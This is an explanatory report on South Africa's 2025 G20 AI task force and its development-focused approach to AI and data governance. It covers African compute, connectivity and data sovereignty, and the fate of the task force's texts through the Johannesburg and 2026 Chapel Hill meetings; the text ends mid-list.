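# The G20 AI task force and its development approach to AI governance

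## What the G20 task force was and how it worked

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which the governments of the world's largest economies discuss common problems and try to agree on policy. South Africa presided over it from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, the first African country to do so. For that year it set up a temporary body, the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. Data governance here means the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share, use and profit from data. Through the task force, South Africa argued that governments should first decide who can build, use and profit from AI, and close the gaps between rich and poor countries. This view of AI governance can be called the development framing.

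### The G20 and its procedures

The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The countries include the United States and China, home to the companies that build most of the leading AI models, as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. South Africa was the only African member until the African Union gained its seat in 2023, under India's presidency. According to the concept note for South Africa's G20 presidency, the members together account for about 85% of world output, 75% of trade and two-thirds of the population.

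The G20 has no permanent headquarters or staff, and its agenda, at first economic and financial, has widened over the years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Participation in the G7 and the G20*. The Presidency of South Africa (2025) reviewed the G20's record during its term and found that members want to continue without a charter, treaty or secretariat and to keep making decisions by consensus. One country presides for a year, steers the agenda and hosts the leaders' summit. The previous and next presidents assist it, which for South Africa meant Brazil and the United States.

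Each G20 project has about twelve months before a new president may drop it. The African Union complained about this at a preparatory meeting in June 2025. In its published statement, *3rd G20 Sherpas' Meeting* (African Union, 2025), it argued that nobody could deal with such complex problems in one year and proposed that working groups and task forces extend their work over three years.

The G20's work each year runs on two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors lead the finance track. The Sherpa track, named after the leaders' personal envoys, covers most other subjects, including employment, trade, health and the digital economy. Officials meet in working groups and prepare texts for their ministers, while the Sherpas oversee the negotiations before the summit. South Africa's Sherpa was Zane Dangor. The foreign ministry notice *South Africa convenes the Second G20 Sherpa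 Meeting* (DIRCO, 2025) lists him as chair of the April session. Outside this structure, "engagement groups" of think tanks, trade unions, businesses and others send recommendations.

None of the resulting texts is legally binding. A declaration carries political weight because every government has endorsed its wording and others can later hold them to it. A text's weight therefore depends largely on who endorsed it.

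A G20 joint declaration needs the consent of all members. *Building camels, not horses* (2025), by the South African think tank Research ICT Africa, describes how officials negotiated one in the Digital Economy Working Group, the Sherpa-track body for digital policy. The think tank had helped supply material for the draft. Delegates then spent four days going through it paragraph by paragraph, with each country proposing changes. They tended to reuse language from earlier presidencies, as one would expect when any member can block a sentence, because wording that has passed before is the easiest to pass again.

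When members do not all agree, the country in the chair can issue a Chair's Statement or chair's summary on its own authority. *G20 Documents*, the document library of the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), describes such summaries as less binding than summit declarations but useful as a record of where discussion stood. Writing on its own authority, G20 South Africa (2025) could say "we have proposed" of its own initiatives and merely take note of everyone else's views in its summary of the February 2025 foreign ministers' meeting. That month's finance meeting also ended without a joint text, and Roelf and Kihara (2025), reporting on it for Reuters, called such summaries a regular feature of multilateral meetings that fail to reach consensus.

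Support for a Chair's Statement varies widely, so the label alone gives little indication of how deeply members disagreed. The G20 Research Group's *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency (Highlights)* (2025) includes a foreign ministry list in which nine ministerial meetings adopted negotiated documents and twelve, including the AI task force's, ended in Chair's Statements. Seventeen countries fully endorsed the energy statement and let South Africa name them in it, but the United States, Argentina, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not join them. At a finance ministers' meeting in 2026, according to the G20 Research Group, China rejected four paragraphs of a seventeen-paragraph chair's text.

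### Earlier G20 texts on AI

AI principles entered the G20's texts in June 2019, under Japan's presidency. Ministers meeting in Tsukuba based them on principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted the month before. G20 leaders then welcomed the ministers' principles as "non-binding". *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation, contains the wording that followed. In 2020 the leaders took note of examples of national policy, and in 2021 they promised to advance the principles with small firms in mind. The New Delhi declaration of 2023 included a passage titled "Harnessing AI Responsibly for Good and All". In 2024, under Brazil's presidency, digital ministers annexed to their declaration a paper on the resources countries need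 to develop and use AI. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, supported the writing of the paper. Four engagement groups also issued a joint statement on AI that year, the São Luís Declaration.

By then Indonesia (2022), India (2023) and Brazil (2024) had held the presidency in succession. G20 South Africa's issue note for the working group, *Digital Economy Working Group*, placed the country's own presidency at the end of this "sequence of developing countries" leading the G20. In April 2025 Solly Malatsi, the minister of communications and digital technologies, told the *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group and Task Force* that Indonesia had stressed connectivity and digital literacy after the pandemic, India had promoted digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and the like), and Brazil had taken up AI for sustainable development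 and the reduction of inequality.

Much of the task force's theme was thus already on the G20's agenda. Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) claims a sharper break, crediting South Africa with extending a "narrow" earlier focus on privacy and security to the whole AI value chain, from minerals and chips through data work and model training to finished services. The extension to mining and data labelling does look new, but "narrow" is hard to reconcile with what Brazil had done the year before. The institutional change was more obvious. G20 digital ministers had been meeting since 2017, but the G20 Research Group lists a separate ministerial meeting on AI only for 2025.

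### Why South Africa wanted a separate body

In its concept note, South Africa justified the task force mainly by its scope. The G20 had discussed AI largely in the Digital Economy Working Group, but the subject was also coming up in work on employment, the environment, education, culture, trade, agriculture and finance. The working group belonged to the Sherpa track, while a task force could draw on both the Sherpa and finance tracks. South Africa proposed three temporary task forces for its presidency, and the other two dealt with inclusive growth and food security. There was a partial precedent for joining AI to data governance. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues recount that during Brazil's presidency the think-tank engagement group was trying to bridge what looked like a fragmented debate on the two subjects.

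South Africa stated its motive more bluntly in a paper for the governing council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The paper warned that Africa and other developing countries would fall further behind without measures to build skills and boost investment (South Africa, 2025). It also said they needed more capacity to protect people from the growing dangers of AI. The concept note presents the same worry as a list of barriers, including unequal infrastructure, scarce talent and markets dominated by a few firms.

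The concept note also tied the task force to work at the United Nations. In resolution 78/265 of 2024, the General Assembly promoted safe, secure and trustworthy AI as a means to sustainable development. In resolution 78/311, later that year, it asked for more international cooperation on building AI capacity. Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. The compact sets out shared principles and commitments for digital cooperation, and its aims for AI include fairness, accountability and human oversight.

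South Africa promised four things from the task force:

- **An "AI for Africa" initiative** to speed up the African Union's continental AI strategy, covering skills, employment, computing infrastructure and policy. Contributions from G20 members and companies were to be voluntary, in money or in kind.
- **A Technology Policy Assistance Facility** to help governments, above all in the Global South (the loose political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), write AI strategies, policies and laws.
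- **Two high-level workshops**, one a dialogue on data governance and the other a showcase of ethical uses of AI for development.
- **A high-level statement** pulling together what all the working groups had concluded about AI and data.

The Digital Economy Working Group kept its own AI programme as one of its four priorities for the year. It planned workshops on AI and inequality and on deepfakes, a toolkit for reducing inequalities connected to AI, guidelines on access to data for researchers and small firms, and a study of the main elements of national AI policy. The study's subject was very close to that of the policy assistance facility. The working group and the task force also overlapped in how they were run. South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies led both, and the task force's first three meetings were scheduled directly after the working group's.

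This let delegates attend both in one trip, but it is open to the objection that the G20 was creating too many bodies. At the June Sherpa meeting, the African Union asked for fewer working groups and task forces and less duplication, warning that "too many priorities means actually no priorities". It did not single out the AI task force, and in the same statement it listed the AI initiative for Africa among the items it wanted in the leaders' declaration.

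### From the first meeting to Cape Town

The first meeting, originally planned for mid-February, took place online on 25 and 26 February 2025. Alfred Mashishi, a deputy director-general in South Africa's communications department, chaired it. The readout reproduced by CAIDP and a foreign ministry report of the second day, carried by InDiplomacy, both list the South African departments for communications, science and international relations as participants. Neither mentions the finance ministry, which is odd because the task force was justified partly as a way to join the G20's sherpa and finance tracks.

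By then, South Africa had added a third workshop, on AI in science, along with AI training for African women and an AI for Africa conference that would include grassroots research networks such as Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane. According to the readout, all G20 members welcomed the task force. The welcome came from officials on a video call, however, and that same month senior US officials stayed away from the G20's first meetings of foreign and finance ministers, according to AmCham South Africa's *G20 Updates*.

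In April the delegates met in person in Gqeberha, where Malatsi opened the working group and the task force together. SAnews, the government news agency, reported his speech on 7 April in *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20* (2025). The deputy minister, Mondli Gungubele, opened the task force's own session. He told the *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development* that it offered a chance to respond to a fragmented approach and to shortcomings in international AI governance. Delegates then discussed the terms of reference, more than four months into the one-year presidency, and received them well "in principle". They also discussed common standards for data quality, privacy and sharing, AI training for public officials, and the Africa initiative, which several said their countries were willing to support.

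The third round took place in June in Limpopo, South Africa's northernmost province. *Minister Malatsi Sets Bold Digital Agenda at G20 Working Group Meeting* (Onyeagoro, 2025) covered the working group's part. Gungubele opened the task force's session and gave the task force a larger role than before, calling it the "nerve centre" for following AI across every G20 working group (*3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*). The task force would map where AI mattered most, seek consistent language on AI in all the year's texts, and "coordinate, track, and advise" without taking control. It had no authority over the other groups, so it could hardly do more than advise. His one example from another group was a modest one, a hackathon proposed by the tourism working group to find AI tools for travel.

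"Knowledge partners", outside organisations that the presidency invites to write papers, run workshops and recommend policy, did most of the drafting and research. Research ICT Africa, one of these partners, describes this work in *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* (2025). The African Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and Research ICT Africa together wrote the task force's main background paper, on data governance priorities for equitable and sustainable AI. UNESCO produced a data governance toolkit and an issue brief on digital skills in the public sector, and set up the policy assistance facility. The G20 AI Task Force's *Chair's Statement* (2025) also acknowledges the OECD, the ITU, the International Labour Organization, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the African Development Bank and the University of Pretoria. UNDP's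 *South Africa sets its ambitious G20 agenda for digital public infrastructure* describes the task force as a platform for building coalitions to keep unequal access to AI from becoming the new digital divide.

These partners had a stake in the agenda, so their accounts need to be read with some care. Research ICT Africa has described itself as the only knowledge partner from Africa, although the University of Pretoria co-wrote one of the working group's papers and the African Union co-wrote one of the task force's. Research ICT Africa's G20 work drew on public money from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The G20 has no staff to write anything, so it could hardly avoid relying on outside writers. As a result, UN agencies and a donor-funded institute shaped much of the task force's material before governments began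 to negotiate over it.

Research ICT Africa reported that by July the talks on digital policy were moving from presentations to outcome documents, and that consensus was becoming harder to reach, particularly on regulating advanced technologies. The three workshops, on data governance, ethical uses of AI and AI in science, went ahead, as Harmse reports in *G20 Task Force Three*. South Africa still intended to finish with a high-level ministerial statement.

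The ministers met in Cape Town at the end of September, later than scheduled. METI's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers' Meeting and AI Task Force Ministers' Meeting Held* (2025), a notice from Japan's economy ministry, gives 29 September for the digital economy ministers and 30 September for the task force. Malatsi opened the task force's meeting by calling it "one of the cornerstones of South Africa's G20 Presidency", according to the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Minister Malatsi Opens G20 AI Task Force* (2025). He spoke of gains in health care, farming, education and public services, and warned, as iAfrica reported, that without strong oversight AI could "deepen inequality, amplify bias and erode trust".

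## The argument about data, computing power, skills and Africa's place in AI value chains

Malatsi's warning in Cape Town that AI could deepen inequality drew on an economic argument that G20 South Africa's *Concept Note and Calendar* made briefly at the start of the country's presidency. Billions of people have no internet access and so gain little from the digital economy. Where people are online, the Global South "risks becoming a site of data extraction" and a source of cheap, unskilled digital labour, while it imports the finished products. Poor infrastructure, scarce skills and other barriers listed in the note make it hard for poor countries to build their own products. South Africa concluded that governments should change who controls data and help poorer countries develop AI themselves.

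The steps need separate evidence because they call for different remedies. A new data centre would not make smartphones affordable in one country or stop another country's data from ending up with foreign firms.

### Internet access

The concept note's figure of 2.9 billion people offline dates from 2021. ITU (2026) now puts the number at 2 billion, almost a third lower, with 76% of the world's population online. But only 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. ITU's 2025 estimate for Africa as a whole was 36%, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*.

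Most Africans who are offline live within reach of a signal. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reported in November 2026 that mobile broadband covered 92% of Africans but only 28% used mobile internet on their own devices. It blamed expensive devices, weak digital skills and a lack of local content and services, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). The operators' own prices matter too. ITU found that a mobile data package in the least developed countries costs a median of 6.1% of average income, three times the usual affordability target.

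In its issue note for the Digital Economy Working Group, G20 South Africa also pointed out that many low- and middle-income countries had over 90% coverage but very low use. The concept note's claim about access therefore holds for Africa, although cheaper phones and data, and services worth paying for, would now help more people than new masts.

### Who earns and who pays

The claim about cheap labour and imported products is harder to test, because it concerns income at every step of the AI value chain.

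South Africa wanted mineral-rich countries and communities to keep more of the export revenue from mining. *From digital dependence to digital sovereignty*, a commentary for T20 South Africa, the G20's think-tank engagement group, went further and rejected the assumption that minerals are Africa's main contribution to the digital economy. It argued that power lies in later steps in the value chain, such as making semiconductors and AI systems, and that Africa should move into them.

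African countries are buyers at the next step in the value chain, chips. The World Economic Forum reports that in some markets one high-end graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation, costs about as much as an average citizen earns in a year. Smaller African buyers also wait a long time for delivery.

Data centres bring both income and expense. South Africa has 55, and President Cyril Ramaphosa expects more than 50 billion rand of further investment within three years (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Equinix and a subsidiary of Digital Realty, all American companies, own some of the main facilities. The host country gets construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue, but a good part of the profit presumably goes abroad.

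Data work includes labelling text and images so that models can learn from them, and screening harmful material. This is the "cheap" labour in the concept note, and Research ICT Africa placed it in the same chain as exploitative work in mines. Neither South Africa nor the think tank gave figures for wages or total earnings, so it is unclear how much income African countries get from this work and how much more the firms at the end of the chain make from it.

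Few African organisations help develop AI models. T20 South Africa's *AI and Africa* puts the continent's share of global AI research and development below 1%, without giving a source. African businesses and governments are mostly customers for AI, and their bills grow as they use it more. Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026) describes AI suppliers moving towards charging customers by the amount of computation they use.

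The money does seem to flow in the direction South Africa described. It is less clear that this is a loss, since most countries import most of their software, and a clinic or a small firm may gain far more from a foreign model than it pays. The better argument against relying on imports is that it weakens bargaining power, because customers with no alternative have to accept the supplier's prices, languages and conditions.

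### Missing data and weaker models

In the working group's issue note, G20 South Africa asserted "a strong link between data inequality and the inequality of AI outcomes", because most Africans are missing from the datasets that developers use to train algorithms.

A language model learns words, grammar and facts from examples. With few examples of Hausa or Xhosa, it makes more mistakes in those languages, and developers who also lack test material may not notice. Using these languages can also cost more. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and the software that splits the text usually works best for the languages most common in its training data. Sentences in other languages often break into more tokens, so a customer who pays by the token pays more for the same meaning.

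South Africa's papers offer little evidence of how large the effect is for African users. The issue note contains no test results. The T20 commentary on AI and Africa claims that only 0.02% of internet content is in African languages, again without a source, and that voice assistants and translation tools often fail to support them. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but these documents don't show whether the gap is a nuisance or makes a service useless. Developers release new models every few months, so even a careful measurement would soon need repeating. Africans who use AI in English or French would see a smaller gap than those who cannot.

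South Africa complained both that companies take too much data from Africa and that their models contain too little African data. Both complaints can be true because they concern different kinds of data. A platform can collect clicks, locations and purchases from millions of Nigerians without acquiring good transcribed speech in Yoruba. But the remedies conflict, because stopping extraction means restricting what companies may take, while filling the gap means collecting more material and letting developers use it.

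An annex to the G20 Chair's Statement, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), summarizes the task force's background paper, *Data Governance Priorities for Equitable and Sustainable AI*, and the related workshop. According to the annex, data governance should both widen access to good, multilingual data and secure consent and compensation for rights holders. It also recommends that public and private money support shared pools of data, with priority for local languages, and that researchers and small firms get access on fair terms.

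The annex also encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI projects "including where they extract data value". This is the closest it comes to a call for platforms to pay for the data they take, but it sets no rate and creates no duty. Work on data access has gone a little further, as Research ICT Africa's *Guidelines for access to data for researchers* has a companion pilot in South Africa to open up African-language datasets.

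### Computing power, electricity and skills

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, but recent estimates all put its share of the world's data-centre capacity at 1% or less. Mzekandaba reported the Africa Data Centres Association's figure of 0.6%, or 360 megawatts (operators measure capacity by the electrical power their machines can draw). The same article gives a world total of 5.5 gigawatts, which cannot be right, because 360 megawatts would be more than 6% of that. A share of 0.6% implies a total of about 60 gigawatts.

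Other sources give higher figures for African capacity. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute Capacity* (Okonji, 2026) cites an estimate of 500 to 600 megawatts by Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics. An official of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, described 500 megawatts as 1% of the world total. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* (2026) reports this alongside a world total of 122 gigawatts, of which 500 megawatts would be 0.4%.

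Africa's share of AI computing power is probably smaller still. Zibi put it at roughly 0.2% of the global total, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* (2026). If companies finished every African project under construction or planned, capacity would grow to about three and a half times its current level, but the data centres association expects Africa's share to stay the same because the rest of the world is building too. The association represents companies that build data centres, so it has an interest in presenting the gap as an emergency.

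Whether Africa needs its own machines is debatable. A researcher in Nairobi can rent a chip in Ireland, and a short network delay makes no difference to a training job that lasts several days. Owning chips is expensive unless they stay busy. Because the purchase price is fixed, a chip used a quarter of the time costs four times as much per useful hour, before electricity, as one in constant use. Many data-centre operators report under-used racks and disappointing returns, according to the World Economic Forum, which suggests that Africa's compute gap may have less to do with new buildings than with chip prices, power costs and the coordination of demand. *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* (2026), a market analysis, similarly cautions investors against speculative overbuilding.

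Supporters of local capacity have several replies. Africa relies on a handful of undersea cables, and GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* connects this to slow responses and a greater risk of outages, which matter a good deal for services used in real time. Governments could create demand for local servers themselves by moving identity systems and financial infrastructure onto them. "When governments localise workloads, infrastructure follows," Zibi said. Countries could also share the cost, as the World Economic Forum's *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (2025) proposes. A customer with a local alternative is also in a better position if a foreign supplier raises its prices or withdraws.

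Renting computing time through a common fund currently looks like better value for research and training. Local facilities suit public services better when those services hold sensitive records, need quick answers and can guarantee steady use. The G20 Chair's Statement would allow both, since South Africa promised to promote "access to computing power in African countries" but did not specify who should own it.

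Baker McKenzie calls the availability of electricity the primary constraint on data-centre expansion, particularly in South Africa. The amount needed is small for the continent as a whole. Running continuously, 360 megawatts of machines would use about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.3% of Africa's demand in 2025, which bne IntelliNews' *Africa's data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities* gives as 1,028 terawatt-hours. But a data centre needs a steady supply in one place, which many African grids cannot provide.

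Powering data centres also raises a question of fairness, because hundreds of millions of Africans have no electricity at home. NJ Ayuk, head of the African Energy Chamber, an energy-industry group, argues that digital infrastructure can strengthen grids and bring in investment if governments get the rules for power right. That may be true where a data centre pays for new supply, but it is less convincing where the centre is given power ahead of households.

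There are fewer figures on skills. The concept note lists a "limited pool of AI talent" among the barriers but does not quantify it, and the T20 commentary adds only that many African universities lack programmes focused on AI. In the issue note, G20 South Africa defined the need for skills broadly, to include regulators and ordinary users as well as developers and data scientists. This is sensible because a country that imports its AI still needs people who can choose and check systems and negotiate contracts.

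### Three meanings of sovereignty

After the leaders' summit in November 2025, William Baloi, a South African government spokesperson, said the presidency had put "AI and data sovereignty for Africa" at centre stage, according to TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025). In the task force's debates, "sovereignty" covered a state's right to regulate, a community's control over its data and payment for its use, and a country's ability to build its own AI, any one of which a government can have without the others.

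The right to regulate AI has the firmest support. In the G20 Chair's Statement, South Africa recorded the meeting's view that each jurisdiction may set its own rules for AI, as long as they respect international law. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, welcomed this in Cape Town as essential for fairness, transparency and accountability. But international law includes trade agreements, which can restrict how a government regulates data.

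The Chair's Statement is weaker on community control of data than the concept note. In the note, South Africa called for a move away from an "exploitative model of data ownership" towards community control and a fair distribution of data's value. Under the statement, access to local-language datasets should respect traditional knowledge, local ownership and "fair remuneration". The same sentence also mentions copyright and the need for innovation, so a publisher or a software company could cite it as easily as a local community could.

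The idea has support beyond the G20. AfriSIG, a school on internet governance that the African Union Commission runs with two civil society organisations, drew up principles in 2025 that include sharing the benefits of data. But it is hard to put into practice. Swahili, for example, has speakers in several countries, and no obvious body could give consent or accept payment for all of them.

The African Union stressed domestic capability. At a summit on AI for Africa held on the same day as the task force's ministerial meeting, Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy chairperson of the African Union Commission, called for investment in computing power, protection of data "as a strategic asset" and African-owned intellectual property. Haddadi's *Keynote Statement* presented the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union adopted in 2024, as a set of principles for making AI serve African development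 while protecting citizens' rights and dignity. Haddadi said that sovereignty in this sense meant entering partnerships from a position of strength, not isolation.

The Chair's Statement encourages "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", to be built through long-term partnerships and voluntary contributions, the same basis as the AI for Africa Initiative. This is an unusual form of sovereignty because it depends on foreign partners choosing to help, but it may be the only form available to countries that make no advanced chips.

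### Sovereignty and the free flow of data

But the annex to the Chair's Statement seems to point the other way when it records that the task force's discussions "referenced the importance of data free flow with trust". This is the idea that data should cross borders easily as long as governments and companies protect privacy, security and other rights. The usual opposing policy is data localisation, which requires certain data to be stored or processed inside the country.

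Data localisation appeals to governments that want domestic capability. The data centres association argues that clear localisation rules create predictable demand for local facilities and make them easier to finance, Mzekandaba reported. The T20 South Africa commentary on digital sovereignty discussed a related concern among developing countries in the World Trade Organization that unrestricted data transfers could undermine local industries.

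African countries also have good reasons to let data move freely across borders. Many African markets are small, and a start-up that must keep separate servers in ten countries will struggle to grow. The regional language datasets that the task force wanted also depend on data crossing African borders. Strict localisation in every country could protect each market but leave all of them too small to support a serious AI industry.

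The two positions are compatible if a government restricts a few sensitive kinds of data, such as health records, and lets the rest move under common safeguards. The Chair's Statement does not make this distinction. It supports cooperation on standards "where appropriate" and leaves the exceptions to domestic law. The drafting process may partly explain this. Research ICT Africa described the companion text on the digital economy as a "contradictory conglomeration of ideas and positions".

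### Citizens and governments

Requiring data to stay in the country may protect people from foreign companies but make it easier for their own government to watch them, because the data remain within its reach. The T20 South Africa commentary strongly favours digital sovereignty but acknowledges this danger, and calls for transparent, independent oversight of AI used by both corporations and governments.

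The G20 Chair's Statement refers repeatedly to human rights and privacy, and its annex mentions the key role of data protection authorities and regulators of access to information. These are the right institutions, but many of them are weak. More than 40 African countries have data protection laws or authorities, and 15 have formal AI strategies, yet Mzekandaba reported that enforcement often lags for lack of staff, money and technical expertise. Where a regulator has no investigators, a stronger right to regulate mostly gives ministers more power. Funding independent regulators would probably do more for citizens than a rule about where servers are located.

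## What governments agreed, what was delivered and what changed in 2026

South Africa wanted every G20 government to endorse its argument about data, computing power and skills. South Africa promised in the concept note, which Timcke (2024) reprinted in *G20 Task Force 3*, a declaration that would "commit the G20" to developing and spreading ethical, accessible and resource-efficient AI. In June 2025 Gungubele still spoke to delegates in Limpopo of a "final G20 ministerial declaration" with the voice of the Global South in every line. Three months later, the Cape Town meeting produced only a Chair's Statement.

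### From joint declaration to Chair's Statement

The fullest account of the Cape Town talks covers the Digital Economy Working Group, whose officials negotiated their own text from 22 to 25 September. According to Research ICT Africa, the United States did not attend in person. In a virtual statement at the start, it disagreed with substantial portions of the draft, said it saw little value in going through it line by line, and recommended that South Africa issue it as a Chair's Statement. The other delegations kept negotiating and agreed a text, but the US representative "effectively vetoed" it when ministers met on 29 September.

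Delegates had already diluted the draft's language on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the Global South to reach agreement. After the veto there was no opportunity to restore that language, so South Africa published the compromise text without the consensus it was meant to secure. *A networked approach to capacity building*, by Research ICT Africa, contrasts the result with "a binding commitment for the G20", but no G20 declaration is binding, so the loss was political rather than legal.

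The task force's ministers met the next day. It is not publicly known who objected to their text or why. The United States is the most likely objector, because it had just rejected the working group's text, which the task force's statement builds on and attaches as an annex. But Research ICT Africa, which worked on both, blames "key G20 Member States", in the plural and without naming them, for not supporting South Africa's wider agenda.

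The agenda had met less resistance in BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Gungubele told the Limpopo meeting that the group's communications ministers had just adopted a "very progressive" declaration without objection. In Cape Town, the South Centre praised the task force for echoing the BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance. That resemblance is unlikely to have helped the text win American support, though no American official is on record as saying so.

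The G20 Chair's Statement appears to be a hastily converted joint declaration. Most sentences begin with "the meeting recognised" or "the meeting noted", but a few still use "we will" or "we encourage". Besides the passages on data and sovereignty, the statement supports the use of AI in public services and calls for international cooperation on AI in science, including better computing infrastructure and shared datasets. It "welcomed" UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility but only "acknowledged" the AI for Africa Initiative, South Africa's most prominent project.

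The finance ministers' October meeting also ended with a chair's summary, which the Bretton Woods Project examined in *G20 chair's summary analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025). But the same ministers agreed a separate declaration on debt, so they could still agree that autumn when the subject was narrow enough.

### The Johannesburg declaration

G20 leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025 and adopted a declaration on the first day. President Donald Trump did not attend and Argentina opposed the declaration, as allAfrica reported in *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025).

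The White House accused South Africa of breaking the G20's tradition of consensus and of having "weaponised" its presidency. According to The Nation Thailand's *G20 split as South Africa pushes through declaration over US objections* (2025), the White House's main complaints were about climate change, renewable energy and debt relief. Vincent Magwenya, the South African presidency's spokesperson, replied that members would not abandon a year's work over "a bilateral diplomatic spat", as the Mail & Guardian reported in *'G20 declaration future-proofed, despite US non-participation', says South Africa's presidency* (2025).

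Both sides had a point. A text that a member rejects is not a consensus text in the usual sense, but if a government can boycott the talks and still block the result, every boycott becomes a veto. For AI, the practical consequence is that the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, has not endorsed the declaration's promises to Africa, even though it does not seem to have been objecting to the AI provisions.

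In the declaration's four paragraphs on AI, the leaders of the G20 (2025) welcomed the task force's work, reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles and committed to promoting cooperation that would "equitably share" AI's benefits and reduce its risks. They listed matters that governments must address, including safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. They also recognised a role for the United Nations "alongside other relevant existing fora", which gives the UN no special authority over those forums.

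The leaders' text barely mentions data governance, although it is in the task force's name, and drops the Cape Town provisions on local ownership and fair pay. The AI section includes data governance as one item in a long list, and the only other reference is a phrase about "high quality and representative datasets". The leaders "welcomed" the launch of the AI for Africa Initiative, which is warmer wording than in Cape Town, but only "noted" UNESCO's facility.

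### The promise on computing power

The concept note listed computing infrastructure among the gaps that voluntary contributions to the AI for Africa Initiative would help fill, but it did not specify how much computing power Africa needed or who would provide it.

The Cape Town text turned this aim into a promise: "We will promote access to computing power in African countries". Because the text is a Chair's Statement, it commits South Africa at most, and South Africa has little computing power to share. In Johannesburg, the leaders kept nearly the whole sentence but changed its opening to "We encourage the promotion of access". Some of their governments could pay for a great deal of computing, but they promised only to encourage others to promote access.

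No government has explained the change. The most likely reason is that finance ministries and leaders' offices read a summit text more carefully than a Chair's Statement and remove anything that could cost money. Outsiders could check a promise only if it specified the amount of computing time, the price, the date and who qualifies. Neither text specifies any of these, so it would be hard to accuse a country that did nothing of breaking its word.

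In September 2026, under the United States presidency, G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a statement that does not mention Africa (G20, 2026). It lists "high performance computing", good data and skilled staff among the things governments need to use AI in public services. Ministers said they would strengthen these conditions "across our respective governments", with international cooperation "where applicable". Most African countries are not G20 members, so this commitment offers them very little.

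The same statement does encourage members to promote access to "secure and trustworthy AI models". That would help African users, but it would leave them as customers, which South Africa wanted to change.

### Money and delivery

The leaders described the AI for Africa Initiative as a "voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, and encouraged "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources". They gave it no budget, staff or timetable, and assigned nobody to record what members contribute. Several delegations had expressed willingness to help in April 2025, but this was not a pledge.

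One early result was the AI for Africa conference, held alongside the ministerial meeting in Cape Town. Gungubele had said it would showcase AI projects from all 54 African countries and connect them to investors. The South Centre's statement to the conference (2025) offered legal and policy help as new financing mechanisms, such as an "AI for Africa Fund", "are explored". So the fund was still an idea less than two months before the summit.

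UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility needs less money because it offers advice. The leaders said the facility would draw on "global experiences and research", but they did not mention its funding or staff, or explain how a government would ask for help. Staffing matters because a few experts can maintain a library of model policies but cannot work alongside dozens of ministries.

Two much larger sums belong to separate projects and should not count as money raised by the AI for Africa Initiative. The United Arab Emirates has pledged $1 billion for AI in Africa, and the African Development Bank and UNDP plan to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035. The first is an offer from one government, while the second is the most that the bank and UNDP hope to attract from others.

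African entrepreneurs were sceptical of declarations from the start. After the summit, TechCabal quoted Matjie as saying that technology "has to go with support for finance" and that African governments, too, must commit to supporting their technology companies. This is a fair criticism of the G20's approach, because governments can buy services from local firms and pay for university computing without a G20 platform.

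### What ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The United States took over the presidency in December 2025 and promised to return the G20 to its "core mission" of economic growth. *The G20 under Trump*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, lists four working groups, on reducing regulation, affordable energy, technological innovation and trade. AI went to the innovation group. The institute grants that a shorter agenda is not a bad idea in itself, since the forum had taken on many subjects under recent presidencies.

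Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, hosted the innovation ministers on 1 and 2 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*).

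The meeting produced a joint ministerial statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, a list of 24 aims in three groups that follow a technology from research to market to everyday use:

- **Research.** Governments should fund basic science, attract private investment and cut the paperwork for grants.
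- **Commercialisation.** They should let firms test products in "regulatory sandboxes", supervised trials in which some rules do not apply, and use public purchasing to create early customers.
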